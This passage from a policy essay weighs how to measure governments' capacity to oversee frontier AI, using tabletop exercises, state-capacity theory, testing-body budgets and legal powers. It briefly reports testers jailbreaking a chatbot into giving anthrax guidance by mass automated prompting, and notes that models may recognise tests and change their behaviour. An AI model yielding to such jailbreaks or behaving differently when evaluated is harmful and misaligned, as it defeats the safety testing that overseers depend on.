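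One week later in the story, the players receive confirmation that AI agents are responsible. They had just said the government needed this attribution, and the scenario supplies it quickly and correctly. This keeps a two-hour exercise moving, but the exercise does not show what the same officials would do after a month of uncertainty, or after a confident briefing that blamed the wrong country.

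The people in the room matter here as well. Smith and colleagues' participant figures add up to 50 places across the four runs, of which current or former government officials filled 17. Eleven of those were in the fourth run. The other 33 places went to analysts, who may know more about AI than most officials but less about what an agency can already do. If a player asks for a capability, it may be missing, or it may exist in a department the player has never worked with. (In a real emergency, a capability that nobody in the room knows about may not be much use either.)

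The requests also depend on the crisis, so a pandemic game unsurprisingly produced a call for biological surveillance. The need to check claims about AI independently is better supported, because it came up when a company claimed to have built AGI and when an AI system attacked infrastructure. It came up again in Europe.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no reliable way to assess the model and had to depend on the developer's account of the risks.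 In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so any leverage the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

These sessions produced some evidence of how participants behaved, as well as what they requested. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem because they had no agreed threshold between the two. Acting against FlowGPT also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, which is a problem of will rather than capacity. Players suggested that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to demand more information from developers.

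Since the participants were senior officials, this exercise is probably better evidence about governments than a game played by students. Still, one of its designers was AISI, whose job is to provide trustworthy evaluations, and the designers chose a crisis in which the government lacked one. The officials may be right that they need independent testing, but an exercise built around its absence was likely to lead them to that conclusion.

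RAND's main answer to this sort of criticism is that the exercises have a different purpose, which Girven describes as preparedness, not prediction. A list of missing capabilities can help with preparedness even if the crisis never happens. Scenario authors also need an estimate of how much difference a capability would make. Smith and colleagues plan to approach this by rerunning Robot Insurgency with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly.

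### One crisis with two delays

In this invented example, criminals are using a frontier model to break into hospital computer systems. The developer discovers this on day 0, when the criminals have compromised ten hospitals, and the number doubles every five days. The government learns about it on day 3 in one version and day 30 in the other. The attacks stop seven days after ministers order the developer to suspend the model.

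Twelve groups of officials play, six in each version, all with the same staff and legal powers. Each group receives only the developer's account of the problem, because a neutral expert briefing would give them an ability to evaluate the model that a real government might lack.

If every group orders a suspension as soon as it learns of the attacks, the result needs no players. After $t$ days the number of compromised hospitals is

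$$N(t) = 10 \times 2^{t/5}.$$

The attacks compromise 40 hospitals if they stop on day 10 and about 1,690 if they stop on day 37. Most of this difference comes from the designer's choice of growth rate. If the number of compromised hospitals doubled every 15 days, the totals would be about 16 and 55.

The players decide whether to act. The early groups see about 15 compromised hospitals on day 3, and the late groups see 640 on day 30. Suppose only two of the six early groups order a suspension straight away, while five of the six late groups do. The other early groups treat 15 hospitals as a routine problem, much as the European officials had trouble deciding what counted as a crisis. If they wait until day 30 to act, they gain nothing from learning 27 days earlier. A scenario author who had defined a capable government as one that "learns within three days" would then need another variable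 for whether officials can recognise a serious warning.

Twelve groups would be too few to settle the question. If the delay had no effect and seven of the twelve groups ordered a suspension, those seven would split at least as unevenly as five to two by chance about 24% of the time, and six to one about 1.5% of the time. Robot Insurgency was run only four times, and its designers adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions, so those runs could not support this kind of comparison. But the sessions last only two hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds, so a larger experiment looks feasible.

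Another version could separate the effects of learning late from those of acting late. The government learns about the attacks on day 3 and immediately orders a suspension, but a court challenge keeps the order from taking effect until day 37. The number of compromised hospitals again reaches about 1,690. Faster incident reporting would have helped the government that learned on day 30, but this one needs an order that takes effect sooner.

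## State capacity in political science and what carries over to AI

Many political scientists would treat a government's capacity to regulate AI as one instance of general state capacity. A state that collects income tax, keeps accurate records, hires officials on merit and enforces court orders can probably learn to supervise AI developers as well. No state will be able to enforce an order against OpenAI if it cannot enforce one against anyone else. If this view is right, scenario authors may be able to use the capacity scores that researchers already publish for most countries instead of a special measure for AI.

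Those researchers disagree about what they are measuring, though. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a review of work across several disciplines, found that definitions and measures were fragmented. The main approaches are easier to compare when applied to one practical question, whether a government can stop a developer from releasing a model the government considers unsafe.

### Giving an order and carrying it out

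In *The autonomous power of the state*, an essay in historical sociology, Mann (1984) distinguished two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a state's leaders can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and implement its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded on a whim but has trouble reaching people out of her sight.

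A government's authority and its reach vary independently. Roman emperors had almost unlimited authority but little reach, while modern democracies can tax incomes at source but must work within the law and answer to voters. Mann adds that democracies are strong against individuals and less powerful groups but weak against dominant ones. A government that easily taxes a nurse's salary may therefore struggle to restrain a company like OpenAI.

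In the last version of the hospital example, a court challenge delayed the government's order, so the government was short of what Mann calls despotic power. Many people would welcome that limit in other cases. If the developer had obeyed at once but criminals had kept using stolen copies of the model, the government would have been short of infrastructural power. Emergency legislation might fix the legal delay but would do little about the stolen copies.

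An author following Mann would record which orders a government can give without the developer's agreement, how long they take to work, and where they apply. Location matters because a state's authority stops at its borders, while a corporation extends its specialised business wherever there is demand. In Mann's example, General Motors rules the assembly of cars, not the territory around Detroit. Britain could ban a model at home but could not stop an American developer from releasing it elsewhere.

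Mann also argues that states have no techniques of power that other organisations cannot use. Scribes in Mesopotamia developed writing to keep accounts for city-states, but simpler scripts later helped traders and small federations rival the empires. Statistics spread from governments to large companies. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities will probably spread just as easily, so a government gains little lasting advantage from inventing one. It needs the ability to run the test on an unreleased model and act on the result.

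### Judging governments by their results

A scenario author might prefer to measure capacity by counting the unsafe models that reached the public. Political scientists often infer state capacity from outcomes in this way. *The Lay of the Land*, by Brambor and colleagues, cites a measure that uses vaccination rates to estimate administrative capability and low violent crime to help estimate coercive capability.

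Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. He advises against measuring that ability by results, because they also depend on the society being governed. In American schools, for example, friends and family affected pupils' results much more than public spending did. Similarly, a year without a dangerous AI release may reflect cautious developers or slow technical progress rather than capable regulators.

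Fukuyama has two further objections. Public services are hard to measure, and measuring them can distort them. For example, teachers teach to the test, and a testing body that has to test a set number of models could choose easy ones. Good results can also hide bad methods. A police state may cut street crime by torturing suspects, and a government could prevent unsafe releases by banning nearly all releases.

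These objections apply most strongly to measures of conditions in society, such as literacy or the number of AI accidents, and less to measures of what a government does itself, such as issuing an order or completing a test before launch. The World Bank blog post *How can we measure state capacity?*, which sides with Fukuyama, similarly recommends measuring results that central agencies produce through their own capacity, because the causes of wider outcomes are very hard to establish.

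Fukuyama would measure a government's capacity and autonomy. He defines capacity as resources and the professionalism of officials. Researchers often use tax revenue as a proxy for capacity, because collecting tax requires an effective administration and the revenue funds everything else the government does. But a government can also choose to collect less tax than it could. The US, for example, raised much more during the world wars. Similarly, a government that has never blocked an AI model may still be able to block one.

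Staff professionalism may be a better guide than tax collection to a government's capacity to regulate AI. Fukuyama thinks it partly explains why developing countries run their central banks much better than they did before the debt crises of the 1980s. A central bank, with its expert staff, resembles a government AI testing body more closely than a tax office does.

Autonomy is officials' freedom from detailed instructions by politicians, and a government can have too much of it. Officials who must follow a rule for everything cannot use their judgment, while those with complete autonomy set their own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did before the world wars. The best level of autonomy rises with capacity, because expert officials use discretion better. Contradictory instructions also reduce autonomy, as they would for a testing body told both to promote its country's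 AI companies and to delay their risky models.

A scenario author using Fukuyama's approach would assess whether a government could stop an unsafe release by recording how many qualified evaluators it has, who appoints them, and whether a minister can suppress or rewrite their findings. Some of CAISI's critics already worry about such interference.

### The link between a decision and its result

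Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government intended. One way to write this is

$$C = P(y \mid p) - P(y \mid \text{no } p),$$

where $p$ is the policy, $y$ is the intended outcome, and the two probabilities describe the same situation with and without the policy.

Suppose a government orders developers to withhold ten models that failed a safety test, and they withhold eight. If they would have withheld five without the order, the government's capacity is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Counting only the withheld models would give 0.8.

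Lindvall and Teorell conclude that capacity itself is impossible to measure, even in principle, because nobody can observe the same release both with and without the order. That seems too strong, since researchers routinely estimate average effects by comparing many similar cases. But real attempts to stop a frontier model are rare, so the problem remains in practice.

They propose measuring the resources that strengthen the link: revenue, human capital (the skill of officials) and information. Governments use these to make coercion, incentives and persuasion more effective. For an unsafe release, a scenario author would ask whether the government can pay for tests, has people who can interpret them, and knows what developers are about to launch. Coercion requires information, because a government can't punish developers for disobeying if it can't tell which ones did.

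Lindvall and Teorell would multiply these resources, because ample revenue does not make up for having no information. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, a government with 0.9 for revenue, 0.9 for human capital and 0.1 for information averages 0.63, while one with 0.5 on all three averages 0.5. Multiplying the scores reverses the order, giving the first government 0.081 and the second 0.125. Multiplication still allows some compensation, since doubling revenue cancels out halving information. If a shortage of one resource would stop the government altogether, using the lowest of the three scores is safer.

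Lindvall and Teorell also use "autonomy" differently from Fukuyama. He means officials' independence from politicians, while they mean the state's independence from society. A state has capacity if it can change what companies do, and autonomy if it can resist their pressure on its own decisions. Even if ministers never interfered, AISI might hesitate to publish a finding that could lead companies to withdraw the access to models they give it voluntarily. A scenario author should record both kinds of independence.

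The definition covers only outcomes that a government intends, which makes it hard to compare governments with very different aims. If an administration does not want to delay any model, researchers cannot examine the link between intending a delay and achieving one.

### One national score or many separate ones

Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), estimated a capacity score for each country in each year from 1960 to 2015. They began with three dimensions: extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and defending territory) and administrative capacity (developing policy and delivering services). Their 21 indicators include tax revenue as a share of GDP, military spending per head, the frequency of censuses and expert ratings of the bureaucracy.

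They treat capacity as a latent variable, something nobody observes directly but which affects all the indicators. With a single latent variable, the model is

$$x_{kit} = c_k + \lambda_k y_{it} + \varepsilon_{ki}.$$

Here $x_{kit}$ is the value of indicator $k$ for country $i$ in year $t$, and $y_{it}$ is the country's unknown capacity that year. The constant $c_k$ sets the indicator's baseline, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is error. A Bayesian simulation finds the range of capacity values that fits all the available indicators together. This method handles missing data well, which matters because a typical country has only 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year.

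Hanson and Sigman also tried models with two and three latent variables, but only the one-variable model converged consistently. They think the three dimensions support one another in practice, since armies, for example, need tax revenue and tax collectors need good records. The resulting score correlates strongly with bureaucratic quality (0.81) and hardly at all with the number of police per head (0.03).

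The score also predicts results that were not among its indicators. Another research team had sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the postal service would return them. The score runs from about −2.3 to 3, and a country one point higher returned about 21 percentage points more of its letters, after adjusting for income. This supports the general view of capacity because it is good evidence that some states are better at administration in general.

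The index has two practical problems for judging whether a government could stop an unsafe release. First, *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, its entry in a database run by the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg, shows that the scores end in 2015, eight years before the first government testing bodies. Second, national scores tend to change slowly. Most countries with high scores in 1975 still had them in 2015, although Uganda and Rwanda rose a great deal and Syria and Venezuela fell. An annual score for the whole state would not show a change as quick as Britain's loss and recovery of early access to models.

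An author could fit the same kind of model to AI indicators but would have very little data. Hanson and Sigman had 8,254 observations, each for one country in one year. Ten governments followed from 2023 to 2026 would give 40.

Fukuyama distrusts national scores because agencies within one state differ so much. He cites a study that measured more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately. He thinks the Indian agency that auctions radio spectrum needs stricter rules, while Hyderabad's water authority needs fewer political instructions. For AI, this would mean scoring CAISI, the White House and the officials who run export controls separately.

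The policy-capacity framework that Wu, Ramesh and Howlett published in 2015 divides capacity more finely. It covers analytical, operational and political skills, and looks for each in individuals, organisations and the wider system. Applied to an unsafe release, the nine combinations suggest questions like these:

| Level | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Can evaluators recognise a dangerous capability? | Can managers finish the tests before launch? | Can officials persuade a minister or a developer to act? |
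| Organisation | Does the testing body receive the model and the data it needs? | Does it have enough staff, money and computing power? | Does it have a direct route to whoever can order a delay? |
| System | Can universities and companies supply independent experts? | Do the rules say who decides, and how quickly? | Would courts, parliament and the public accept the order? |

*Measuring Individual-Level Analytical, Managerial and Political Policy Capacity* describes a survey based on this framework that measures the skills in the top row. A count of staff and budgets can easily miss political skill, which Narayan needed to lobby for access. The completed matrix doesn't show how to combine its nine answers. For example, if nobody has the authority to order a delay, the other eight answers may not matter.

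### What changes with frontier AI

General state capacity is largely the ability to reach millions of people. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a few firms build frontier AI, so governments can use the law to keep track of them without a massive increase in state capacity. On this argument, a country with mediocre tax collection could still supervise frontier AI if it had good evaluators and the developers were on its territory.

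This works only while dangerous capabilities stay with a few firms. Ball himself expects those capabilities to spread to smaller actors that governments will find hard to track. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, containing it means finding and policing many users, which takes ordinary police, courts and records. General capacity should therefore count for more in a scenario with powerful open-weight models than in one where three companies keep their models on their own servers.

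The components of capacity also seem less closely connected in frontier AI than in Hanson and Sigman's data, where strength in one dimension usually depends on some strength in the others. Britain leads the US on funding for testing but appears to trail it on leverage. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a scenario author shouldn't infer one component from another.

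A strong correlation across all countries is weak evidence of differences within a small group of similar ones. Hanson and Sigman's index easily separates Somalia from Singapore, but the US, Britain and the larger EU states are all rich countries with established bureaucracies. They probably differ less in general capacity than in their legal powers, their access to models and whether the developers are based there. General capacity is more useful as a minimum requirement, because a very low score is a good reason to doubt that a government could carry out any AI policy. A slightly higher score is only a weak reason to rank Britain above the US.

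The concept of autonomy applies well to AI regulation, and if anything it matters more there, because the companies a government has to judge also hold the models and much of the expertise. Lindvall and Teorell's test also applies, since a scenario author can ask what the developer would have done without government pressure whenever a release is delayed.

Their test also helps with a complaint about Fukuyama's approach. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) reports that several scholars thought he focused too much on governments and ignored governance by private actors. Ball wants more private governance. Under his proposal, private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers who volunteer. Those developers would then be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Under Lindvall and Teorell's definition, state capacity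 depends on whether the government's policy changes what developers do, whoever runs the tests. A scenario author would therefore need to know whether the government could spot a lax certifier and withdraw its authorisation.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) applies policy capacity directly to frontier AI. It proposes a six-part framework, much of which concerns ministries and courts that use AI themselves. Xavier acknowledges that the article does not test the framework. In the two parts relevant to unsafe releases, Xavier wants public institutions to monitor what AI systems can do and to agree in advance on "if-then" triggers that tighten controls when certain capabilities or incidents appear.

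An agreed trigger might have helped the European officials who spent part of their tabletop exercise debating whether they faced a crisis. It would also be fairly easy to code, because researchers would only need to check whether a government had published one by a given date. They would have to wait for an incident or run an exercise to learn whether ministers would act on it.

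## Staff, budgets and computing power

One argument for measuring a government's capacity by its resources is that it needs skilled staff to use its legal powers. An agreed trigger for tighter controls is useless if nobody in government can tell that a model has reached it. A law can require a developer to hand over a model and answer every question about it, but a government without skilled testers won't know what to ask or whether to believe the answers.

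The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. This work takes rare skills and a good deal of computing power, and a government can't assemble either in the first week of a crisis.

Resources are also easier to observe than most other parts of capacity. Governments publish budgets, sometimes years ahead, and anyone can convert them into a common currency. By contrast, usually only an insider can know whether a test result changed a developer's mind.

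There is some evidence that funding makes a difference. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the better-funded body, and none found by CAISI. This evidence covers only two companies' documents, however, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

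### The published figures

| | 2025 | 2026 | Plans and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (year from April) | £66m, later raised to £69m | £60m | £60m a year to 2029/30, plus £120m over an unstated period |
| CAISI (year from the previous October) | $10m | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan | $20m a year in a House bill |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds AISI. In April 2025, it allocated AISI £66 million for the year (DSIT, 2025). In October, it published plans to give AISI £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). According to DSIT (2026), the 2026/27 figure is £9 million, or 13%, below the previous year's final budget, so that budget must have been £69 million. Because prices rise while the planned budget stays flat, the official plan until recently was for AISI to shrink slightly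 in real terms.

The plan changed in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. The announcement gives no period for this money, though it does for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for a new AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million were spread over the three years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A measure of Britain's resources based only on AISI's budget would leave out this unit.

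Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

Headcounts are vaguer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, and DSIT gives the same figure for the institute in its annual report for 2025/26. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees for the whole institute, which is hard to reconcile with that figure because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. "More than 100" is also only a minimum, like AISI's count of "over 30" tested models.

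Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If AISI has about 100 people, CAISI has at most 33.

The European Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. That figure was a planned total for the whole office, which also promotes AI research and innovation, so it isn't comparable with AISI's count of technical staff. A useful figure would include only the people who can evaluate a frontier model.

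Pay limits whom these bodies can hire. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). The New York Times reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the same phrase when he told Congress that CAISI needed money to attract talented people for limited periods.

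Short stays bring in recent industry experience but make headcount harder to maintain. A body with 100 technical staff who stay two years on average has to hire 50 people a year to remain the same size, or 25 if they stay four years. A scenario that gives AISI 200 experts in 2030 therefore includes an assumption about recruitment in every year before then.

Computing power is the hardest resource to compare. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, 25 times its annual budget. But that is the value of a national programme that AISI does not own and shares with other researchers. In the US, much of the government's computing power belongs to the Department of Energy, and some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI there or to another department. The number of chip-hours testers use in a year would be a much better indicator than the price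 of the machines.

### Is CAISI's budget one-sixth or one-eighth of AISI's?

Transformer wrote in mid-2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. In November, the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Neither gives the AISI figure it used. The New York Times' currency conversions imply a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which gives these ratios:

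| AISI budget | Against CAISI's $10m | Against $15m, including the loan |
|---|---|---|
| £60m (2026/27) | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| £66m (2025/26, original) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £69m (2025/26, final) | 9.2 | 6.2 |

The Associated Press' ratio fits AISI's current budget and CAISI's regular funding. Transformer's ratio fits AISI's budget for the previous year and includes the American loan. An opinion piece in Mint used a third combination, £66 million against $10 million, although AISI's allocation had already fallen to £60 million.

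The best comparison of what each body could spend in mid-2026 is £60 million for AISI against $15 million for CAISI, or 5.4 to one. For a scenario set in 2030, $10 million is the better figure for CAISI because the loan will have run out. Scenario authors can defend either figure as long as they say which one they used. The gap in staff is likely to be smaller than the gap in money. If AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the people, it has less than twice as much to spend per person, and some of that goes on research grants to outside teams.

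Congress has considered narrowing the gap. H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, about a quarter of AISI's current budget. The bill's sponsor, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, said in July 2026 that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, a quarter more than AISI gets now.

Accounts differ on why the bill does not include the larger sum. FedScoop reports that Obernolte proposed $100 million in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources say such amendments were never formally introduced because a procedural rule bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, currently $20 million. A law that authorises spending does not provide the money, which Congress has to appropriate separately, so an author coding US resources for a past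 date should count only appropriations.

### How public budgets compare with developers' spending

Developers spend far more. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that in January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. That is more than 1,500 times AISI's four-year allocation of £240 million, though both are multi-year plans and Stargate may not spend the full amount.

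AISI can find a frontier model's weaknesses without training one, so it would be wrong to conclude that it is 1,500 times too small. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where a government agency crashes vehicles and analyses the damage. A crash laboratory costs far less than a car factory. AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, despite OpenAI's far larger budget.

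Unlike cars, AI models may recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so AISI has to study whether they do. AI agents also make testing more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now need to examine every step, since an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct booking. If developers release more agents that work for longer, checking them will probably cost more, even if checking a chatbot's answers does not.

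The spending gap matters most for recruitment, since developers can outbid any public body for the same few people. It can also make governments dependent on the companies they are supposed to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is funding it with £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and is not a regulator. However, a testing body that relied on similar credits would have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. Comparing public testers' budgets with what developers spend on testing their own models is a better way to judge whether the testers can keep up than comparing them with the cost of data centres.

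### What CAISI's budget did not register in 2026

CAISI lost much of its independence within a year, even though it had strong staff and some official support and Congress did not cut its budget.

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under an executive order by President Biden. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from its name and told it to focus on national security, foreign AI systems and voluntary standards. It kept well-regarded experts, including Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

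In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director.

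In May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. That month the government also imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

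By 12 October the centre had become CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). That day, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The request for informal reports to the White House became public in November, when two anonymous former officials described it to the Associated Press. The White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

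An index based on appropriations would give CAISI the same score at the start and end of this period, or a higher score at the end if it included the loan. A count of technical staff might have been a better measure, since the Associated Press mentions departures, but it would not show that the remaining staff could no longer publish.

AISI's leadership has also changed, so turnover alone does not explain the difference. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, left for a more senior job in DSIT, and Adam Beaumont took over as interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. A scenario author who records turnover should note why leaders left as well as how many.

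### Would CAISI benefit more from money or authority?

Kratsios and Obernolte both want CAISI to have more money, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to provide it. They reasonably argue that CAISI cannot do AISI's work at a fraction of the cost. More staff could also make CAISI harder to ignore, because other agencies would come to depend on its expertise. But Burns lost his job for reasons unrelated to funding, and a larger budget would not have let CAISI publish its reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that $20 million would let CAISI do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

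Transformer argues that CAISI's main problem is a lack of authority, because no federal agency or AI company is legally obliged to act on its findings. H.R. 9363 would at least write CAISI's functions into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, though a president could still remove its director unless the law restricted dismissals. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

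AISI's capacity is hard to measure by either its budget or its legal powers. Its funding did not guarantee it access to models. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a government spokesperson called it the world's "best-funded, best-resourced" institute of its kind when responding to the news that Anthropic had withheld one. AISI's influence doesn't come from legal powers over developers, because it has none. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its former chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister. In late November 2026 it briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks from AI. He repeated its warning to a parliamentary committee and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

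AISI's closeness to Downing Street looks a lot like what CAISI's critics fear in Washington. Both bodies have staff who answer to or advise people around the head of government. The clearest difference is that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that briefed him, whereas the Trump administration stopped CAISI's reports. But AISI also keeps much of its research private, and a prime minister who disliked its conclusions might be less keen to publish them. Even so, a scenario author could check whether a testing body still publishes findings that its government might find inconvenient, which its budget does not show.

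## Legal powers over frontier developers

Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI because no British law required it to share the model. Under such a law, it would have had to hand the model over or accept a penalty. The best reason to measure capacity by statute is that, without legal powers, even highly skilled officials can only make requests that a developer is free to refuse.

A statute also applies to companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. In August 2026, the European Commission demanded information under the EU AI Act from AI developers, including Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Either side can end a voluntary arrangement, but a government usually needs its legislature's consent to repeal a law. Legal powers are also easier to code than expertise or influence, because statutes are public and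 dated, and two people who read the same clause will usually agree on what it permits.

### A scale of five powers

A law can let a public body do up to five things to a frontier developer:

1. demand documents and information
2. test a model or inspect the company
3. order changes, such as stronger safeguards
4. stop a release or withdraw a model
5. fine the company

The list runs roughly from mild to severe, except that fines mostly serve to back up the other powers. Some laws allow fines without allowing any tests, so a single score from 0 to 5 would be misleading. A scenario author should give each power its own value, using a coding rule such as this:

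A power exists "on paper" if a law in force on the date lets a named public body use it on a frontier developer even if the developer objects. It is "in use" if dated public evidence shows that the body has used it on at least one frontier developer.

A law that a governor has signed doesn't count until it takes effect. The table shows what each law allows once it is in force.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | UK (AISI) |
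|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; penalties only above $500m revenue | As in California | None |
| Demand documents | Yes | Specified documents only | Specified documents, including audit reports | No |
| Test or inspect | Yes | No | No, but developers must hire an auditor | Only by agreement |
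| Order changes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stop or withdraw | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | None |
| Enforcing body | Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general | None |
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | – |

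The table covers only powers in these AI laws. State attorneys general can also investigate companies under general consumer law, and data-protection law applies to AI developers in Britain. Neither gives AISI or its American counterparts the power to demand an unreleased model.

### How far the EU's powers go

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text, including the July 2026 amendments), a provider "shall supply" the documents or information that the Commission requests. If these are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must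 address, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's procedure and defines access broadly. Access can cover a model's source code, its weights (the numbers the model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can match what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. Testers who rely on a developer's voluntary cooperation have to negotiate for both the access and the logging restriction.

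Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In the earlier hospital example, where the number of compromised hospitals doubled every five days, the total would grow about 18-fold in 21 days. The procedure therefore includes interim measures for emergencies. Before opening a case, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

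Because of that condition, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 if a developer followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model. Interim measures may also be open to legal challenge. They appear in the procedural regulation but not in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the Act does not contain.

### How the American state laws work

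California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can sue them if they don't follow it. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

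SB 53 largely enforces promises that developers write themselves. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon, while another promises only that senior staff will "carefully consider" the risk. If both release such a model, only the first has clearly broken its framework. This gives developers a reason to promise less. The law limits the problem somewhat by requiring every framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds and outside assessment. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

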